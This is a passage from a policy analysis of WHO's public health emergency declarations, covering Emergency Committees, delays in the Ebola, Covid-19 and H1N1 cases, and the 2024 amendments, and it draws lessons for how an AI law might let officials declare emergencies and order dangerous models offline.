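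Normally the Director-General convenes an Emergency Committee, choosing its members from a standing roster of experts. At least one member should be a nominee of the affected country. That country can present its views to the committee but can't have the meeting postponed to do so. Carmen Dolea's *Current practice in implementing the IHR provisions* explains that the committee's report includes members' differing views without attributing them. The Director-General then makes the final decision, sends it to every state with the committee's views, and informs the public. The committee's advice isn't binding, and in July 2022 the Director-General declared mpox an emergency although the committee had not reached a consensus.

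The affected country can later propose ending the emergency and argue for it before the committee, but it has no quick way to appeal to anyone else. Disputes between a country and WHO over the Regulations go to the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO's members, which is far too slow to help during an outbreak.

On 17 May 2026 the Director-General declared a public health emergency of international concern over an epidemic of Ebola disease from the Bundibugyo virus in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. According to WHO (2026), this was the first time a Director-General had done so before convening a committee. The committee met two days later and agreed with him.

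The Regulations are a little unclear about the committee's role. One paragraph lists the committee's advice among the things the Director-General must consider. Under another, if he and the affected country agree there is an emergency, he then asks the committee about recommendations. If they can't agree within 48 hours, the committee also advises on whether there is an emergency. The faster route, in which he declares an emergency before the committee meets, therefore depends on the country's agreement. He had consulted both health ministers before he took it.

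An AI law could copy this procedure. If a developer accepts that its model is dangerous, officials could act at once and take outside advice afterwards. If the developer objects, experts could hear both sides before officials act. But 48 hours is a long time if criminals already have the jailbreak, so officials would still need a way to act in the meantime.

WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) gives the reasons for the declaration under each part of the definition:

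- The event was extraordinary. The Congolese province of Ituri had reported eight confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths, and no approved vaccine or treatment existed. Eight of the first 13 samples tested positive, which pointed to a much larger outbreak than anyone had detected.
- Other countries were at risk. Two travellers from the Congo, with no apparent link to each other, had tested positive in the Ugandan capital within 24 hours.
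- The response needed coordination, because nobody knew how far the disease had spread and the affected countries needed help to control it.

The Director-General acted on ten confirmed cases and treated the uncertainty about the true number as a reason for concern. WHO had to correct the statement the same day, after a supposed case in Kinshasa tested negative. Because the reasons were public, any reader could see that the finding didn't depend on that case. The outbreak turned out to be far larger, with 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths in the Congo by 17 November, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). The next day, the Director-General kept the emergency in force.

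### Recommendations that nobody has to follow

Once a PHEIC exists, the Director-General must issue temporary recommendations to governments. He has to consider whether a less restrictive measure would protect people equally well. WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) shows how the recommendations can vary by country. WHO advised the two countries with Ebola cases to isolate patients, monitor their contacts for 21 days and screen departing travellers. It advised neighbouring countries to get laboratories and response teams ready. It advised other countries mainly to inform travellers and prepare to detect cases, and did not recommend that they suspend flights or refuse entry.

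Temporary recommendations lapse after three months unless the Director-General renews them, for up to three months at a time. WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) records that he updated the Ebola recommendations in August, and WHO announced another update on 27 November. The PHEIC itself lasts until the Director-General finds that the event no longer meets the definition. The recommendations can't continue past the second World Health Assembly after the declaration, although the Assembly endorsed continuing them beyond that limit for polio and Covid-19.

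The Regulations define these recommendations as "non-binding advice". A government can ignore them, or it can go further and close its borders. A government that significantly interferes with international traffic must give WHO its reasons, but WHO can't fine it or make it stop. The binding duties in the Regulations are mostly to watch for outbreaks, report them and answer WHO's questions.

### The nine emergencies so far

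| Event | Declared | Ended |
|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | 25 April 2009 | 10 August 2010 |
| International spread of polio | 5 May 2014 | Continuing |
| Ebola in West Africa | 8 August 2014 | 29 March 2016 |
| Zika virus and neurological disorders | 1 February 2016 | 18 November 2016 |
| Ebola in the eastern Congo | 17 July 2019 | 26 June 2020 |
| Covid-19 | 30 January 2020 | 5 May 2023 |
| Mpox, first emergency | 23 July 2022 | 11 May 2023 |
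| Mpox, second emergency | 14 August 2024 | 5 September 2025 |
| Ebola (Bundibugyo virus) in the Congo and Uganda | 17 May 2026 | Continuing |

There were only nine declarations in seventeen years. At 35 new events a month, WHO would have recorded about 7,000 in that time. Dolea counts ten events that reached a committee up to 2023, of which seven became PHEICs. The other three were MERS (a respiratory disease), yellow fever and an Ebola outbreak in the Congo's Équateur province.

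All nine emergencies involved viral diseases. The Regulations also cover chemical and radiological events, but no Director-General has yet declared a PHEIC over a hazard that someone owns, such as a leaking factory. There is therefore little evidence of how well the procedure would work against a company with lawyers and a product to defend, which is the usual situation with AI.

### The 2024 amendments

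Critics have long complained that an event either is a PHEIC or isn't, with nothing in between. After Covid-19, a review committee proposed a lower-level notice that would tell countries how to keep an event from becoming a global crisis. Negotiators considered a similar "early action alert", but member states rejected it. Dolea suggests, correctly, that announcing a committee meeting already works as an alert, though an informal one.

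Instead, the member states added a higher level, the "pandemic emergency", which came into force on 19 September 2025. It is a PHEIC that comes from a communicable disease and meets all four of these conditions:

- it has spread widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it is exceeding those countries' capacity to treat people, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so;
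- it requires rapid, fair and stronger international action that involves the whole of government and society.

The Director-General declares the new level by the same procedure, and his recommendations remain advice, so it mainly serves as a stronger warning. In May 2026 he found that the Ebola epidemic did not qualify for it. For AI, the lower level that member states rejected would probably be more useful, because many reports will, like Amazon's, be worrying enough to need a quick response but too uncertain to justify the strongest one.

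Eleven countries rejected the 2024 amendments: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States. The US government sent its rejection on 18 July 2025, according to New India Abroad's *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules* (2025). Seven countries said they needed parliamentary approval first and would withdraw their rejections once they had it. The other four, Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States, seem mostly to have objected to interference with their sovereignty. They objected even though they could ignore the regime's emergency recommendations, which is discouraging for anyone who wants an international body to have the power to stop AI systems.

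### One secretary and ninety days

The United States has a much simpler procedure for domestic health emergencies. Under section 319 of the Public Health Service Act, one cabinet member, the Secretary of Health and Human Services, can declare a public health emergency after consulting whichever health officials the secretary considers necessary. The Act doesn't define "public health emergency", though it mentions diseases, disorders, outbreaks and bioterrorist attacks. Secretaries have also declared emergencies for hurricanes and the opioid crisis. No expert committee has to meet, and nobody has a right to a hearing beforehand.

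The secretary must notify Congress within 48 hours. The declaration ends after 90 days unless the secretary ends it sooner or renews it for another 90. The Act doesn't limit the number of renewals, so some emergencies have lasted for years.

A section 319 declaration mostly gives the government more money and flexibility. The secretary can draw on an emergency fund, if Congress has put money in it, and can make grants and extend reporting deadlines. If the president has also declared an emergency or a major disaster, the secretary can waive certain rules of Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes. A hospital could then be paid for treating patients in a tent in its car park, for example.

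Section 319 does not let the secretary withdraw a product from sale. Federal quarantine orders, emergency authorization of unapproved medicines and legal protection for their makers come under other provisions, which have their own conditions. An AI law could separate its powers in the same way. One declaration might release money for urgent testing and let hospitals switch software without following the usual purchasing rules, while an official who wanted to shut down a model would have to make a further finding.

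### An alarm and an order

When the Director-General declares a PHEIC, governments and companies decide for themselves whether to close factories or ground flights. An AI declaration would usually come with an order, and people would lose a tool they were using that day. This difference matters more than any detail of the procedure because it changes how much harm a mistaken declaration would do. WHO could reasonably declare an emergency on ten confirmed cases partly because a false alarm would have done fairly little harm, although governments sometimes respond to outbreaks with travel bans that WHO advises against. A legislature that copied the definition of a PHEIC into an AI law and attached a shutdown power to it would be using a test for issuing warnings to justify a much more drastic measure.

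It could avoid this by giving officials a separate power to issue warnings. In the Friday case, they could warn hospitals within the hour based on one credible report, and take the model offline only if a laboratory confirmed the jailbreak or the danger was too great to wait. Public warnings are trickier for AI than for disease, because announcing that a popular model has an unpatched jailbreak helps criminals find it. Officials would often have to warn the developer and the likely victims privately first, much as WHO shares early information with governments in confidence. A developer that considers the finding minor, as Anthropic did in June, can also disagree with a warning and leave the model running, so somebody still needs the power to give an order.

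## Delay and political pressure in health declarations

WHO's Director-General can declare an emergency within days of learning about an outbreak, and did so for Ebola in May 2026. Other declarations have taken months. The table shows the number of days between the first public notice and the declaration for each of four outbreaks.

| Outbreak | First public notice | Declaration | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
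| Ebola in West Africa | 23 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 |
| Ebola in the eastern Congo | 1 August 2018 | 17 July 2019 | 350 |
| Covid-19 | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 30 |
| Ebola (Bundibugyo virus) in the Congo and Uganda | 15 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | 2 |

The three longer delays had different causes, so a reform that removed one cause would have left the others in place.

### West Africa, 2014

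The West African Ebola epidemic began in a forested part of Guinea in December 2013. Guinea reported it the following March, and by the end of that month it had reached Liberia. *Lack of Cultural Competency in International Aid Responses* argues that the outbreak met the legal criteria for a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) by then. In April WHO called the outbreak "unprecedented" at a press conference, but other countries didn't mobilize. Margaret Chan, then Director-General, declared a PHEIC on 8 August, when governments had reported about 1,700 cases and more than 900 deaths.

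WHO's governing board asked for an outside review. In May 2015 the reviewers still couldn't explain why warnings from May to July 2014 had achieved so little, according to Medical Xpress' *Experts denounce WHO's slow Ebola response (Update)* (2015). In its final report, the Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015) called the delay "unjustifiable" and listed many causes:

- Some national authorities at first denied that they had cases, or how many, partly because they feared the economic consequences of openness.
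- The data were poor. Families hid patients, organizations defined cases differently, and some would not share their figures.
- WHO's leaders worried about challenging governments and about the damage to the affected countries' trade.
- Critics had attacked WHO for declaring an emergency over H1N1 influenza in 2009.
- WHO had no level of warning between an ordinary outbreak notice and a full PHEIC.

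Poor data might excuse delay in April, but hardly in July, when three countries had been reporting cases for weeks. Experienced WHO staff, some of whom had been working in the field, had written to their superiors about how serious the situation was. The panel concluded that either the messages never reached senior leaders or the leaders didn't see their significance. It thought WHO had hoped to manage the crisis through diplomacy.

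The historian Mark Honigsbaum, drawing on internal WHO documents and interviews, gives a different explanation in *Between Securitisation and Neglect* (2017). He argues that by 2014 global health officials no longer regarded Ebola as a likely international threat but more as a neglected tropical disease, and that their systems for ranking risks treated it accordingly. If he is right, a braver Director-General would have helped less than the panel supposed, because the warnings had already been misclassified. The two explanations are compatible, and the panel noted that earlier Ebola outbreaks had been small and contained. Officials who receive dozens of reports of harmless jailbreaks could easily make the same mistake with a dangerous one.

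The criteria may also have drawn attention to the wrong facts. *Strengthening the Detection of and Early Response to Public Health Emergencies* points out that the Regulations mention a country's need for outside help but give more weight to factors such as the current number of cases. It recommends making that need a primary condition for a declaration, since the epidemic quickly overwhelmed the region's health services. For AI, a similar condition would be whether the developer can contain the problem alone, which officials could often determine before they could count the victims.

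### The eastern Congo, 2018–19

On 1 August 2018 the Congolese government announced an Ebola outbreak in North Kivu, a province with many armed groups. The government had reported promptly, WHO had good data, and health workers soon had an experimental vaccine. Yet the declaration was slower than in any of the other five Ebola outbreaks that Think Global Health's *Charting Ebola Responses* (2026) compares.

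The Emergency Committee met in October 2018, April 2019 and June 2019, and each time advised against a declaration. Ebola had not crossed a border by the first two meetings, but before the third, infected members of one family carried it into Uganda. The committee accepted in June that the event was extraordinary and might spread between countries, but it thought formal recommendations would not improve the response. Its acting chair, Preben Aavitsland, said that the Congo had little to gain from a declaration and potentially a lot to lose. In July an infected man reached Goma, a large city on the Rwandan border. The committee met again three days later, and the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared the emergency. By then there had been about 2,500 cases and almost 1,700 deaths.

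In June the committee had partly replaced the legal question, whether the event itself met the definition of a PHEIC, with the practical question of whether declaring an emergency would do any good. The practical question is reasonable to ask before choosing measures, but it is a poor test for a declaration, because people outside the room can no longer tell whether "no" means that the danger is small or that the experts fear the reaction.

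The fear of travel restrictions had some basis. Within weeks of the declaration, Saudi Arabia stopped issuing visas to people from the Congo, and Rwanda briefly closed its border with Goma. But the World Bank also announced up to $300 million for the response within a week. The Congolese health minister, Oly Ilunga, accepted the decision but said he hoped it had not resulted from pressure by groups that wanted to raise money. So a government can suspect political motives even when a declaration comes almost a year late.

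### Covid-19

WHO staff found a public notice from Wuhan about a cluster of pneumonia cases on 31 December 2019. They asked China to verify it on 1 January and received an answer on 3 January, after the 24-hour deadline. Chinese officials confirmed on 20 January that the virus was spreading from person to person. The Emergency Committee met on 22 and 23 January and could not agree on whether the outbreak was an international emergency. Tedros, the WHO Director-General, did not declare one, and pointed out that nobody had yet seen the virus spread between people outside China. By 30 January it had spread between people in at least four other countries. The committee met again that day, and Tedros declared an emergency.

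The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19* (2021) concluded that by 22 January 2020 the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an emergency declaration. It argued that WHO should not have waited for evidence that the virus spread between people. New respiratory viruses usually do, so officials should have presumed that this one did unless the evidence specifically pointed the other way. WHO had told countries only that such spread was possible.

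The panel put much of the blame on the Regulations, which require WHO to verify reports step by step and keep some of them confidential, while rumours and scientific data spread worldwide almost instantly. Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic* quotes the panel's verdict that the alert system was "too slow—and too meek". The IHR Review Committee, a separate group of experts reporting to the same World Health Assembly in May 2021, was less critical of the rules. It put more blame on countries that had ignored them and on WHO for not fully using its powers. Both views can be right, because Tedros was free to declare an emergency without the Emergency Committee's agreement, but the procedure made it easier to wait.

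### How much of the delay is political

Hoffman and Silverberg (2018), in *Delays in Global Disease Outbreak Responses*, compared the responses to H1N1 in 2009, Ebola in 2014 and Zika in 2016. They separated delays in noticing or understanding each outbreak from delays in getting governments and international bodies to act. Slow political mobilization caused almost twice as much delay as poor surveillance, according to a summary by York University, where Hoffman is a professor.

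The paper also considers seven hypotheses about what makes the response faster. The three cases didn't fit the hypotheses that the world responds sooner to deadlier diseases or to those that threaten more people. H1N1 was the least severe of the three and got the fastest response. It had reached three countries when WHO declared an emergency, whereas Zika had reached 21. The cases did fit the hypotheses that the world responds faster to new diseases, outside holiday periods, and when US citizens are infected. In all three, WHO declared an emergency within a few days of the first infections among Americans.

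Three cases are too few to establish any of this, and Hoffman and Silverberg offer the hypotheses for others to test. The pattern with American patients also has a possible innocent explanation, since a virus that reaches them has often travelled far, and American laboratories identify it quickly.

The 2026 Ebola outbreak does not fit their findings well. WHO received laboratory confirmation of the first American case, a surgeon working in the Congo, on 20 May, three days after the declaration (WHO, 2026). Almost all the delay came from poor surveillance. Semafor's *Ebola spread undetected for months, WHO says* (2026) reports that genetic sequencing later showed the virus had been spreading since February, and that doctors had mistaken some early cases for malaria or typhoid. The usual field tests in the Congo do not reliably detect the Bundibugyo virus, so health workers had to send samples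 across the country to Kinshasa. Think Global Health reports that WHO first heard of a suspected outbreak on 5 May but waited ten days for the test results before announcing it.

Such waits are common. *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* notes that WHO generally needs a laboratory result and the national authorities' consent before it verifies an outbreak. The laboratory result protects against false alarms, while consent mainly protects the government, although it also helps WHO keep its access to the country. An AI law could require laboratory confirmation without requiring the developer's consent. But however fast the procedure is, officials can't declare an emergency over a hazard that nobody has looked for.

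### Whether an earlier alarm would have helped

An earlier declaration probably would have made a difference in the West African Ebola epidemic. About 94 per cent of the roughly 28,600 cases came after the declaration. Ashish Jha, who served on a separate review panel from Harvard and the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, called the late alarm WHO's "most egregious failure", according to Splinter's *Before you pile on WHO for failing to curb Ebola*. But *A Critical Appraisal of the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations (2005)* summarizes reviews which held that most of the 11,000 deaths might have been preventable with better preparation and a faster, more coordinated response, a much larger change than an earlier declaration. Even after WHO declared the emergency on 8 August, the United Nations took until September to set up a special mission. Had WHO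 declared in June, an equally slow response would still have started with several hundred cases instead of several thousand.

The case is much weaker for Covid-19. WHO made the declaration on 30 January, eight days after the committee's first meeting. The virus had by then reached 19 countries, and the committee said strong measures could still interrupt its spread. Many governments took serious action only around 11 March, 41 days later, when WHO described the outbreak as a pandemic and there were already 118,000 reported cases in 114 countries. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response called February 2020 "a lost month". It thought most governments had failed to appreciate the threat, and that waiting had seemed less burdensome than acting while the danger was uncertain. Helen Clark, the panel's co-chair, said that with an earlier declaration "we might still have ended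 up in the same place", according to the Inquirer's *World could have prevented COVID-19 catastrophe*.

WHO's defenders can therefore say, with some justice, that the world ignored its warning, but the warning was mixed. When WHO declared the emergency, it also advised against travel and trade restrictions and praised China's response. The panel complained that the Regulations put more emphasis on what countries should not do than on what they should. A minister who read the statement of 30 January could have concluded that the situation was serious but under control.

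The panel reviewed 28 countries and found that those that recognized the threat and reacted quickly fared much better. Many of them, especially in East and South-East Asia, had been through SARS and already had clear lines of command. They had received the same warning as other countries, so the difference lay mostly in their preparation.

In 2026 the declaration came almost as fast as possible, but the epidemic has still killed thousands of people. The virus had already been spreading in a war zone for three months. Donors pledged money quickly, but Africa's public health agency, Africa CDC, alleged that the pledges shrank from $500 million to $290 million within a week. Six months later, people were still dying without reaching a clinic, and 452 of the 720 deaths WHO counted in the three weeks to 17 November occurred outside treatment centres. The declaration may well have helped, but nobody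 can say by how much.

An emergency order against a hosted AI model depends much less on other people's cooperation than a WHO declaration does. Once the developer obeys, the model stops for everyone, so a day's delay or a mistake matters more than it did for Covid-19. For an open-weight model, officials would depend on others to act, much as WHO does, and many of the people they warned might wait before acting.

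### China, the United States and WHO

In April 2020 President Trump suspended US funding for WHO and accused it of helping to cover up the spread of Covid-19. That July his administration gave notice that the United States would leave. President Biden cancelled the withdrawal in January 2021, but Trump ordered it again on his first day back in office in 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Trump wrote in the order that WHO had mishandled the pandemic and other crises, had failed to reform, and could not show that it was independent of its members' political influence. He also objected that the United States paid far more than China.

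Some evidence supports the charge that WHO deferred to China. On 14 January 2020 WHO publicly repeated a Chinese finding of no clear evidence that the virus spread between people. Tedros flew to Beijing two weeks later, met President Xi Jinping and praised China's openness. However, the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response notes that WHO was also warning that human-to-human transmission was possible and telling health workers how to protect themselves. Outside experts, not WHO staff, made up the committee that split on 22 January, and nobody has shown that China swayed them. WHO can't enter a country without permission, so its defenders see the praise as necessary for access. Such courtesy is hard to tell from deference, perhaps even for the officials themselves.

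WHO's response to Ebola suggests that it defers to governments generally, not only to China. In 2014 it hesitated to challenge Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, which are among the world's poorest countries and have little power over it. This deference is not very surprising, because WHO belongs to its member governments.

WHO's dependence on donors adds to the pressure. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel found that less than a quarter of WHO's programme budget came from members' fixed dues. The rest came from voluntary contributions, which donors largely restricted to purposes they chose. A government that WHO offends may deny it access to an outbreak, and a rich one may also cut its funding. The US withdrew partly to punish WHO for giving in to a powerful member, but the withdrawal has also shown WHO how much funding it can lose by displeasing one.

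Officials also face pressure not to declare an emergency. Critics said WHO had frightened people unnecessarily over H1N1 in 2009, and the memory of that criticism was one reason it hesitated over Ebola five years later. The same could happen with AI. Whatever motivated the June 2026 order against Anthropic, the officials who receive the next warning will remember how people reacted to the order. An agency that needs developers' goodwill to test their models will also have a reason, like WHO's, to avoid conflict with them.

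### Why governments and companies hide bad news

A government that reports an outbreak can expect other countries to punish it. During the West African Ebola epidemic, more than 40 countries imposed travel or trade measures beyond what WHO recommended. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel found that few of them told WHO about the measures, and that some refused to justify them when asked. The affected countries lost trade and had trouble getting medical staff and supplies. Any health minister who watched this would have learned not to report an outbreak until it was certain.

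The bans can also make the disease harder to control. In 2026 WHO advised every country to keep its borders open, saying that closures push people towards informal crossings where nobody checks them. A government that closes its border still looks decisive to its own voters, while much of the harm falls on people elsewhere.

The 2015 panel proposed insurance payments, triggered by WHO's risk assessments, for countries that report outbreaks, and sanctions like those in trade law for countries that impose unjustified bans. Chatham House's *Ebola Report Misses Mark on International Health Regulations* (2015) objected to the sanctions. It described the rules on travel and trade as part of a bargain in which the affected countries and WHO also had duties, such as watching for outbreaks and responding to them. It argued that they had not met those duties, so other governments had reasons to ignore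 the rules and would never vote for sanctions against themselves. That prediction seems right, although it does little to help a country that did report honestly.

AI developers face a similar choice. Suppose a company discovers a dangerous jailbreak in its own model. If it reports the problem, officials will take the model offline, which will cost the company $100 million. If it says nothing, there is a one-in-five chance that someone else will find the jailbreak, and the company will then face the same order plus a fine for concealment. Silence has an expected cost of $20 million plus a fifth of the fine, so reporting is cheaper only if the fine is above $400 million. If officials promise companies that report promptly a narrower order that costs only $50 million, reporting is cheaper once the fine is above $150 million. The example leaves out lawsuits, reputation and conscience, which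 favour reporting, and the company's hope of quietly fixing the problem before anyone notices, which favours silence.

WHO can't stop 40 governments from punishing a country that reports. With AI, the government that receives the report usually also imposes the penalty, so legislators can require it by law to treat honest reporters more gently. The law could, for instance, promise to let a company try a patch before losing the whole model, unless the danger was too urgent. Without such a promise, developers probably learned from the June order to be careful about what they tell the government, even though Anthropic agreed afterwards to give quick notice of significant jailbreaks.

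A company reporting on a rival has the opposite incentive. It loses nothing if officials shut down the rival's model and may gain customers, so it has a reason to exaggerate. Amazon had mixed incentives in June because it had invested heavily in Anthropic but also made its own models. Officials should still welcome outside reports, since the developer may be the last to volunteer one, but they need to check them and ask what the sender stands to gain.

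### The argument over an intermediate alert

The 2015 panel thought a lower level of alert would let WHO warn other countries and gather its experts before it was ready to declare a PHEIC. WHO passed the idea to an IHR Review Committee, according to WHO (2015) and CIDRAP's *WHO independent panel calls out Ebola response flaws*. That committee supported a lower level in 2016, but member states didn't create one. Several of the experts who met about Covid-19 on 22 and 23 January 2020 thought it was too early for an all-or-nothing declaration, and their committee asked WHO to consider an intermediate level. Member states rejected the idea again after the pandemic.

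The formula for false and missed alarms supports the panel, because a less damaging alert requires less evidence, so officials can issue it sooner. They might well have issued one in April 2014 and on 22 January 2020.

An intermediate alert might not have changed what happened next. Most governments did little after the strongest alarm available in January 2020, and they would hardly have done more after a weaker one. Officials could also settle for the lower level because it is more comfortable than declaring a PHEIC. The Emergency Committee came close to issuing an intermediate alert in June 2019, when it called Ebola a health emergency for the Congo and its region but not an international one. That statement attracted far less attention than the PHEIC declaration a month later. Governments might also impose travel bans at the lower level, because the name of a disease frightens people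 more than WHO's classification of it. If so, a mistaken lower alert would be almost as harmful as a mistaken PHEIC, and the main argument for an intermediate level would fail.

Health Policy Watch's *Ebola Outbreak Is a Deadly Regional Threat* points out that a PHEIC has been only WHO's second-highest level of alert since member states added the pandemic emergency. When Tedros declared a PHEIC in 2026, he could therefore make clear in the same statement that he was not using the highest level. That may have made the declaration a little easier, but one case is not enough to be sure.

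The objections are weaker for AI, because a law can attach different binding requirements to each alert level. At the lowest level, a developer might have to preserve its records and let a government laboratory test the model within a day. At the next level, it might have to block one kind of request, and it would have to take the model offline only at the highest. In the Friday case, officials could start at the lowest level. The law could then require them to raise the level or withdraw the alert within a few days, and to publish their reasons, so that they don't stay at the lowest level out of caution.

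## What expert committees contribute and where they fail

A Director-General or a cabinet secretary can seldom judge a new virus or a new jailbreak without help. Outside experts can supply the missing knowledge, and their agreement may persuade people who distrust the official. WHO has convened Emergency Committees since 2009, which provides a long record of how such experts behave when evidence is thin and the consequences are large.

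### Advising, vetoing and deciding

A committee can advise the person who decides, have a veto over that person's decision, or make the decision itself. WHO's committees only advise. The Director-General doesn't have to follow their advice but normally has to hear it before declaring an emergency, which takes some time. The only exception so far is the Ebola declaration of May 2026, which came two days before the committee met. One named person answers for the result, but a nervous official can still shift blame to the experts, who can tell themselves that the decision was never theirs.

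If the committee has a veto, the official can act only with its agreement. This would have given Anthropic some protection if the June 2026 order was retaliation, since outside experts would have had to agree to it. But the official must wait for the committee even in urgent cases, and if nobody declares an emergency, the official and the committee can each blame the other.

A committee veto also reduces false alarms but causes more real dangers to be missed. Suppose an official alone would declare an emergency in 90 per cent of dangerous cases and 20 per cent of harmless ones, and a committee is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently. If both must agree, false alarms fall from 20 to 4 per cent of harmless cases, but missed alarms rise from 10 to 19 per cent of dangerous ones. If a missed alarm is nine times as harmful as a false one, the veto helps only when fewer than about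 one in six cases are dangerous. The veto makes less difference either way if the official and the committee rely on the same faulty report, because they will then tend to make the same mistakes.

The nine members of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee set interest rates themselves by majority vote, and the Bank publishes how each of them voted. One person's grudge or timidity matters less in such a group. But no single member is responsible for the outcome, none of them is elected, and in an emergency enough of them have to be reachable at short notice.

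### How committees have applied the criteria

Mullen, Potter and colleagues (2020), in *An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees*, compared all the committee statements they found on WHO's website up to early 2020. The 66 statements covered nine events: 22 were on polio, ten on MERS, nine each on H1N1 influenza and Ebola in West Africa, six on Ebola in the eastern Congo, five on Zika, two each on yellow fever and Covid-19, and one on Ebola in Équateur. They noted which of the three parts of the PHEIC definition each committee stated or implied as a reason, and the wording it used.

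They found that committees often didn't say which criteria an event met, and that different committees read the same criterion differently:

- Committees treated ignorance about the virus as a reason to call H1N1 and Zika extraordinary. MERS and Covid-19 also came from new and poorly understood viruses, but their committees never called either of them extraordinary.
- Some committees accepted a risk of international spread, while others seemed to want spread that had already happened. The polio committee counted the Hajj, the annual pilgrimage to Mecca, as a reason to continue its emergency. The MERS committee did not count the Hajj as a risk factor.
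- For H1N1, polio and Ebola in West Africa, it was enough that the event needed a coordinated response. For Ebola in Équateur, the committee wanted the whole international community to support the response but advised against an emergency, partly because the existing response was already "rapid and comprehensive".

Two outbreaks in 2016 show how inconsistent the committees' advice could be. The Zika committee recommended declaring an emergency without mentioning a risk of international spread or a need for coordination, although 25 countries in the Americas had reported cases. The yellow fever committee found both a risk to other countries and a need for more international support, but advised against declaring an emergency.

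The study covers only what the committees published, so some may have reasoned well but explained themselves badly. Judging what a statement implies is also partly a matter of opinion. Mullen and colleagues read the first H1N1 statement as calling the event extraordinary, while *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?*, a later analysis of 101 statements, found no explicit mention of this. Their disagreement is a sign of how vague the statements were. The later analysis also found some improvement. The average statement grew from 1,020 words before Covid-19 to 2,992 afterwards, and the 2022 mpox committee was the first to discuss all three criteria clearly and in substance.

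Mullen and colleagues recommended that committees consider the evidence for each criterion in turn. They also wanted WHO to write guidance on what the criteria mean, train members in it, and add legal experts, because no committee had included a specialist in global health law. An AI law could easily require all of this. Legal experts would help because engineers can tell whether a jailbreak works but may have no special insight into what a legislature meant by "imminent".

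### The secret committee of 2009

WHO issued two separate alerts for H1N1. Margaret Chan, then Director-General, declared a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) on 25 April 2009, the day her expert committee first met. On 11 June she moved the outbreak to Phase 6, the top of an influenza pandemic scale that WHO no longer uses. Some advance vaccine contracts took effect at Phase 6, so her decision was worth a lot of money to the manufacturers. The committee had 15 members and an adviser, and WHO kept all their names secret except that of the chair, John Mackenzie.

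The pandemic turned out milder than many experts had feared, and critics accused WHO of raising a false alarm to benefit drug companies. In June 2010 the *BMJ*, a medical journal, published an investigation by Cohen and Carter, *WHO and the pandemic flu "conspiracies"*. According to Fierce Pharma's *WHO hits back over H1N1 conflict of interest claims*, the investigation reported that three scientists who helped prepare WHO's 2004 pandemic guidelines had received payments from Roche and GlaxoSmithKline, which made antiviral drugs. Paul Flynn, a British member of parliament who had written a critical report for the Council of Europe, called it "a pandemic that never really was", according to Scientific American's *Flu experts rebut conflict claims*.

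The payments concerned guidelines from five years earlier and did not show that anyone had influenced the advice on H1N1. But outsiders couldn't check whether the members of the secret committee had similar ties. Chan replied that "at no time, not for one second," had commercial interests entered her decision-making. *World Health Organization Scientists Linked to Swine Flu Vaccine Makers* reports that she defended the secrecy as a way to protect the members' independence while they worked, and that she promised to publish their names and interests afterwards.

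WHO kept that promise in August 2010, when the emergency ended. Five members and the adviser had declared potential conflicts of interest, and WHO had judged none of these conflicts serious enough to exclude anyone.

An outside Review Committee then examined the affair. Its report, WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), found no evidence that companies had influenced, or tried to influence, the advice or the decisions. It also found that WHO had delayed Phase 6 until the virus was undeniably spreading through communities in several parts of the world. Several governments had pleaded for such a delay at the World Health Assembly in May 2009. Eight members of the Emergency Committee and the adviser replied when the reviewers wrote to them. Some thought Phase 6 had come too late, and none thought it had come too early.

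The delay is stronger evidence than the lack of incriminating documents, because people trying to trigger vaccine contracts would probably not have waited. Some critics doubted the reviewers' independence. According to Intellectual Property Watch's *Possible WHO Industry Conflict on Pandemic Flu Under Investigation* (2010), the *BMJ* reported complaints about an "incestuous approach" to choosing them, since 13 of the 29 already had roles under the International Health Regulations. However, the reviewers had full access to WHO's internal documents and criticized WHO quite freely.

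The reviewers argued that people should judge the alarm by what experts knew in 2009. Of 899 patients in Mexican hospitals that spring, 58 became critically ill, and 41 per cent of them died. The virus also hit young people unusually hard. A strong alarm was reasonable given those figures, and officials had to order vaccine while the virus's severity was still very uncertain.

But WHO had made the suspicions worse. It defined a pandemic only by how far a disease had spread, but one of its web pages described pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". In May 2009 its staff removed the phrase without notice, so critics could claim that WHO had secretly changed the definition to fit a mild disease. WHO took almost five months to answer the charge about drug companies. Before the major decision to move from Phase 4 to Phase 5, Chan had spoken only to the committee's chair,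 vice-chair and rapporteur.

After the reviewers released their draft, Chan said it had cleared WHO of declaring a fake pandemic "to line the pockets of industry", according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Committee Nears Final Review of WHO Performance on H1N1 Pandemic* (2011). She summarized the finding on corruption fairly, but the reviewers had also concluded that WHO should have published the names from the start.

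### The split over mpox in 2022

Mpox, then called monkeypox, spread in 2022 to dozens of countries that had never had it, mostly among men who have sex with men. The Emergency Committee met on 23 June, when 47 countries had reported 3,040 cases. Eleven members thought it was not an international emergency and three thought it was. Tedros, the Director-General, followed the majority.

A month later there were more than 16,000 cases in 75 countries, and five people had died. Fifteen of the committee's 16 members met by video for seven hours on 21 July. Nine opposed a declaration and six supported it. Tedros declared an emergency two days later and disclosed the split when a journalist asked.

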